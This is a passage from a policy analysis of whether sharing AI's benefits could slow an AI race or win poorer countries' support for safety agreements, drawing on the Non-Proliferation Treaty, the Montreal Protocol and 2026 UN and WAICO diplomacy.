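The nearest real example of this bargain is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States with nuclear weapons promised to share civilian nuclear technology, and the others promised not to build weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise sharply within a decade. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

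Stafford and Trager think the promise of civilian technology helped, but the evidence is mixed. Several studies link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater chance that a country will pursue weapons. One of these, by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, also finds that countries in the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. American and Soviet protection gave many countries another reason not to build a bomb. The treaty came after the leading states had nuclear weapons, so it is better evidence about keeping others out of a race than about slowing the leaders.

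There is even less evidence about promises to share money. OpenAI limited its early investors' returns from 2019 to 2025 but still competed hard, launching ChatGPT during that period. This was a poor test of a pledge that covers every competitor and most of the money at stake, because the limit was very high and OpenAI's rivals had made no similar promise.

The models show what rational companies and states would do under stated assumptions, and they are not field evidence. Real executives may race for fame or power, or because they think they would handle AI more safely than anyone else. Giving away profits would do little to weaken these motives. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to include market share or economic power, but a company can give money to a fund for Malawi much more easily than it can give away some of its influence.

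### Sharing with countries outside the race

Most of the countries that a poorest-first rule would favour aren't trying to build frontier AI. Giving Chad cash or a crop-forecasting service doesn't change the gap in AI between the United States and China. Such aid could slow the race only if it were paid for out of the winner's gains, under a promise made in advance. The same aid paid for from ordinary taxes would help people in Chad just as much but wouldn't change the incentive to race.

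Shared compute on the scale that poor countries can use would hardly affect the race either. Cassava's plans for five African countries come to about 15,000 chips. That is less than 0.1% of the world's AI computing power if each chip is roughly equal to an H100.

There are exceptions. Chips or model weights sent to a third country could end up with a rival, and a middle-income country with many engineers could become a competitor itself. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that extra competitors make a race more dangerous when technology spreads easily. These risks don't apply to cash for poor households and barely apply to a small model that reads X-rays.

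Sharing could also speed up the race if it makes winning more valuable. A country that accepts American or Chinese help on the condition that it use only the donor's AI may remain the donor's customer for decades. Competition to sign up poor countries would then give the United States and China more to gain from winning. A fund that let recipients choose their suppliers would avoid this, and giving cash would be the easiest way to do so.

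## Whether benefits win poorer countries' support for safety agreements

Most poor countries aren't trying to build frontier AI, but a safety agreement might still need their support. The usual proposal is conditional sharing, in which a country gets money or access to AI only if it accepts obligations such as safety rules. Dennis and colleagues argue that this could solve a collective action problem. Every country may gain from common rules, but each may prefer to leave the burden to others, especially if it fears that the rules will hold back its own AI industry. Reserving benefits for members gives countries a reason to join. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also suggests that shared access could encourage states to take part, but treats the idea as speculative.

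### What poorer countries could trade

Some middle-income countries could contribute a lot to safety agreements. Malaysia could stop smugglers from moving advanced chips through its ports, and in July 2025, under American pressure, it began requiring permits to export American AI chips. Countries with cheap power could refuse to host data centres for reckless developers. India or Brazil may one day build frontier models, and it would probably be easier to agree on rules with them before they do.

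Every member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, so the 43 LDCs have 22% of the votes with about a seventh of the world's people. Their support would also make it harder to dismiss safety rules as a way for rich countries to protect their lead. But the Assembly can't make a company in California follow safety rules, so these votes are worth less to a frontier state than control over chips.

Suppose a safety agreement would cost Malaysia $300 million a year in lost business, and Malaysia's cooperation is worth $2 billion to the other members. Any payment between those two sums leaves both sides better off. The agreement might cost Chad $1 million, mainly for regulators, and Chad's cooperation might be worth $3 million. The most the other members would pay is about $57 per inhabitant for Malaysia and about 14 cents for Chad.

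### Four earlier bargains

| Agreement | Benefit for poorer countries | Condition | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Since 1990, a fund that pays the extra cost of replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Phasing out the chemicals, ten years later than rich countries | Every UN member |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Civilian nuclear technology | No nuclear weapons, and inspections | All but five UN members |
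| Clean Development Mechanism (1997) | Money from selling carbon credits | Ratifying the Kyoto climate treaty, with no limit on the country's own emissions | Most developing countries, though China and India hosted over two-thirds of the projects |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | A share of vaccines, tests and treatments | Sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous germs | World Health Organization members adopted it without the United States, and it needs 60 ratifications |

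The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that money can win support. China and India stayed out at first, partly because they expected it to be expensive to replace the chemicals in refrigerators. In 1990 rich countries promised a fund of $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both governments had asked for help, received a specific offer and then changed their position, which is much stronger evidence than a speech asking for money.

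Countries had another reason to join besides the fund, because members had agreed to stop trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's success. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman called the fund a "partial success story" in the title of their 1996 study. The fund never operated without the trade restrictions, so its separate effect remains uncertain.

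The fund has since approved about $4 billion of spending. It pays only the agreed extra cost of complying, so the countries that used the most chemicals, China above all, have received the most money. An AI fund that worked the same way might pay Malaysia to monitor its data centres but pay Chad almost nothing.

The evidence on nuclear technology is less encouraging. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The last section described studies linking civilian nuclear help to weapons programmes. One of them, Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), covered more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that the risk of a weapons programme rose with such agreements, especially when the recipient faced a military threat. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar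 pattern for help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with making and processing nuclear fuel.

Countries that want nuclear weapons may also seek civilian nuclear help, which would produce the same pattern even if the help had no effect. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and exposes the country to costlier sanctions.

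None of this shows that civilian technology persuaded countries to join the treaty. Most members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, so they gave up little by joining. The IAEA also helps countries outside the treaty, such as Pakistan, which weakens the incentive to join. Still, some of the agency's help suits very poor places. In the 1990s, it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing sterile males. An AI agreement could similarly offer crop forecasts instead of the technology its members most want to control.

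The Clean Development Mechanism paid for projects in developing countries that were supposed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Rich countries bought the resulting credits and counted them towards their own emissions targets. Developing countries didn't have to limit their emissions in return, so the scheme is weak evidence that benefits can persuade a country to accept a costly rule. It may even have discouraged such rules, because a factory couldn't easily sell credits for a cut that its government already required.

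Much of the money also did little to cut emissions. Martin Cames and colleagues, in *How Additional Is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), judged that 85% of the projects they assessed were unlikely to have produced the full reductions claimed. Africa hosted only about 3% of the scheme's projects. Dennis and colleagues write that many technology transfers under the scheme came with restrictive intellectual property terms, which made it hard for recipients to adapt the technology.

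In the pandemic negotiations, poorer countries had virus samples that rich countries needed. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a bird flu virus because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later, WHO members agreed that vaccine makers who received flu samples would have to offer something in return, such as 10% of their pandemic vaccines.

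The Pandemic Agreement extends this idea to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production, at least half of it free. But governments left the detailed terms to an annex and agreed not to open the treaty for signature until they had adopted that annex.

ASIL's *Building the Ship while Sailing* describes how negotiators weakened many provisions of the WHO's pandemic treaty. In the final hours they argued over the words "mutually agreed" in the passage on transferring technology. Some European states wanted to add "voluntary", but several developing countries feared that this word would undermine their existing right to override patents. *The WHO Pandemic Agreement*, an analysis of what the treaty means for Africa, warns that ambiguous commitments on equity threaten the treaty's implementation.

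The talks show that poorer countries will bargain hard for a share of the benefits, but they don't yet show that promising a share changes what those countries do. Poorer countries also had more leverage in the talks than most of them have over AI, because a dangerous virus can appear first in a very poor country, whereas the most capable AI models come from two rich or middle-income countries.

### What developing countries asked for in 2026

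The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, was governments' first chance to discuss AI together under a General Assembly mandate. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The Group of 77 (2026), speaking jointly with China for most developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for lasting help with skills and institutions, working sources of finance, and future meetings that lead to practical cooperation. It also endorsed safe AI, human oversight and accountability, but said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can carry them out.

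That last demand resembles the Montreal bargain, since a country without trained staff can't test a model or inspect a data centre. But the Group of 77 didn't offer to accept any particular limit on AI in return for help.

The South Centre is an intergovernmental research body of developing countries. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for the proposed Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer, and national control over data used to train models. The South Centre also wanted developing countries to help write safety standards. Money alone would not meet this demand, because a country can receive a great deal of help without having a say in the rules.

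Some civil society groups asked for stricter rules without asking for payment in return. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that two networks from developing countries wanted a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI systems that threaten human rights, including spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. They also wanted a public computing facility for researchers in poorer countries and "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental treaties under which richer countries take on more of the burden. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026) lists ending "AI extractivism" first among their demands. These groups don't speak for governments, but their position suggests that some people in poorer countries want safety rules for their own protection.

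Developing countries also disagree about what AI governance is for. Three international lawyers noted in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Group of 77's statement did not mention human rights, although Uruguay, which delivered it, mentioned them in its own statement. They found that governments said little about a forum to stop AI from threatening peace and security. Access to technology was the common theme, and the lawyers thought it was the most likely to produce real commitments.

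The co-chairs' summary has a similar emphasis. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement: AI's promise and wider effects, unequal capacity, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation. None is a limit on frontier AI. A frontier state that wanted such a limit would have to propose it, and might have to offer access in return.

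### Votes and declarations

Developing countries have already supported a modest form of AI oversight without being paid for it. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and risks. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and the Group of 77 regretted that the United States had forced a vote.

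The panel can't restrict anyone's AI, so these countries gave up almost nothing by supporting it. The vote shows that many poorer countries don't object to international work on AI risks, but it gives little evidence about whether they would accept inspections of data centres.

The declaration from India's AI summit that same month was also easy to support, because the cooperation it sets out is voluntary and non-binding. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in endorsing it. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Senegal and Tanzania, both LDCs, among the endorsers and describes a voluntary charter for wider access to AI. Endorsers accepted general language about secure and trustworthy AI alongside promises of wider access, but nobody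 had to do anything to qualify for that access.

The clearest case of AI access changing behaviour involves a rich country. G42, a state-backed AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese hardware as it sought American chips and a partnership with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But the condition for access concerned American security, and the Emirates had money, energy and a location that American companies wanted.

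### Competing offers from China and the United States

China is making its offer partly through a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more signed within about two weeks. The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) includes eleven countries that were LDCs at the time, including Ethiopia, Mozambique and Zambia. Three-quarters of LDCs, including Chad, were not on it.

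At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system, according to *Fair access and shared benefits* (Yan, 2026), an editorial in Chinese state media. The training places come to seven or eight a year for each of about 130 developing countries. The weather system could do much more for poor farmers if warnings reach their phones.

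We can't tell from these promises whether benefits win support for safety rules, because WAICO requires so little of its members. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that any state can apply and that the agreement sets no entry criteria. Members pay contributions, which may take their level of development into account. WAICO aims, among other things, to address AI's risks, but states do not have to pass a safety law before they join.

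The timing is also inconclusive. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed the treaty on 31 July, two weeks after Xi's speech, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They may have wanted the training places, but Xi had offered those to developing countries in general, and two weeks is a short time to decide to join a treaty.

Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO attracts members with the prospect of AI capabilities. She adds that sudden changes in American policy may make China look like the steadier partner. But she thinks WAICO is so far mostly a new label for projects China was already running with individual countries. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues in the same collection that China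 wants to spread a model of governance that favours state control of information.

WAICO is also at an early stage. In November 2026, China became the first founding member to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, so WAICO could begin work with China and two other members.

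The American offer is more commercial. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House science office, announced new finance to help developing countries buy American AI and Peace Corps volunteers to help them use it, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He also said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", and argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks cuts developing countries off from the AI economy.

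China's ambassador in Geneva also objected to such pressure, saying that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

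Neither the United States nor China is making access depend on strict safety rules, and competition between them would make it harder for either to start. If Washington asked Kenya to license its data centres in return for chips, Kenya could turn to Chinese open-weight models instead. Suppose the American package is worth $100 million to Kenya, the Chinese one is worth $70 million, and Kenya can accept only one. Kenya would accept American safety rules only if they cost it less than $30 million. A joint offer from the two countries would remove this problem, but it would also leave Kenya without an alternative.

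Some people in developing countries would resist early regulation even if it came with benefits. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said at the Shanghai conference, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning." He thought countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026).

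### Pressure on weak states

An offer becomes coercive when a country has no real choice but to accept it. If Malawi's hospitals depended on an American diagnostic system, a threat to switch it off would force the government to accept almost any rule. Dennis and colleagues worry about conditions that have little to do with safety, such as a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use only the supplier's cloud.

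The Montreal Protocol also put pressure on countries that stayed outside, but it gave developing countries real power over its fund. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee, as many as rich countries. An AI agreement could copy this and set only conditions that also apply to its rich members. That would partly meet the South Centre's demand for a role in setting safety standards.

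Conditions may also fail to change what governments do. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, studied 220 programmes in which the World Bank lent money in return for economic reforms. Success depended mainly on domestic politics, such as whether an elected government was in power. They found no evidence that the factors the World Bank controlled affected success. Similarly, a government that sees no use for a safety agency may set one up in name only.

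### Promises that may not last

A country might accept safety rules and then lose the benefits it was promised. Dennis and colleagues point out that this could leave it worse off than if nobody had offered anything, because it would have made plans that depended on the help.

Poorer countries have good reasons to be wary of promises from more powerful ones. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but by the OECD's count they first reached that figure in 2022. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory, and in 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

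*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make promises more believable. Each side could take small, reversible steps, so that neither gives up much before the other has delivered. An international body could check that benefits arrive, and the giver could place valuable assets in escrow that it would lose if it broke the deal. These methods work best when the benefit is money, since a company can't put next year's model in escrow. A frontier state may also become so powerful that losing a deposit no longer matters to it.

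China's offer also has a credibility problem. Its open-weight models are free to download, but the economist Alicia García Herrero warns in the CEIAS collection that the companies that develop them earn little from the models themselves. If those companies run out of money, recipients will keep the old models but may not get new ones.

### Rewards for making trouble

Rewarding countries for cooperation can encourage them to threaten to withhold it. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year the United States agreed to arrange two civilian reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year if North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years and had some value, but the deal then collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

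The same problem arose under the Clean Development Mechanism, where the motive was profit. Some refrigerant factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste. Michael Wara calculated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. When European governments moved to stop buying these credits, an official of China's carbon credit fund warned that factories would stop burning the gas, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

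An AI agreement could reduce this temptation by setting one published rate for each obligation, roughly as the Montreal fund does when it covers agreed costs, and by ruling out payment for programmes started after the talks began. But if a country with a dangerous AI project threatened everyone, other governments would probably pay, and the money might come out of aid to countries like Chad.

### A floor with conditional extras

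Attaching conditions to benefits may hurt the poorest people most, though they have no power to meet those conditions. Denying a Sudanese mother a health service because of Sudan's civil war would be hard to justify, even though the war is a good reason not to send the government advanced chips. If a donor withdraws help worth $20 a year from someone on $700, that person loses nearly 3% of their income, while an official on $60,000 may lose nothing. A prioritarian would give that loss great weight, and a sufficientarian would object to any penalty that pushed people further below the minimum.

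Donors can avoid this by guaranteeing a minimum of help without conditions and attaching conditions only to extras. The minimum could include cash, medicines, weather warnings and small models that pose little danger. The extras could include large numbers of chips and access to the most capable models. Safety rules are clearly relevant to the extras, which a reckless government or a criminal group could misuse.

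The drawback is that an unconditional floor gives donors less leverage. Suppose a government values the floor at $50 million a year and the extras at $30 million:

- If safety rules would cost it $20 million, it accepts them for the extras alone.
- If the rules would cost $60 million, it accepts them only if refusing would also lose it the floor.
- If the rules would cost $100 million, it refuses either way, and a conditional floor would only take help away from its people.

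A guaranteed floor therefore weakens the bargain only in the middle case. The poorest countries will usually be in the first case, because they have no frontier industry to restrict and their main cost is paying for regulators. Donors could cover that cost directly, as the Group of 77 asked. The middle case also assumes that the government cares enough about its poorest citizens to give way when donors withdraw help from them.

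Most of the extras would go to countries such as Malaysia that can use them, so the spending would have to be justified by its effect on safety. By the calculation used for the $100 billion deal with a rival state, spending $1 billion on extras instead of on people in extreme poverty would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about one in 5,700 to be worthwhile.
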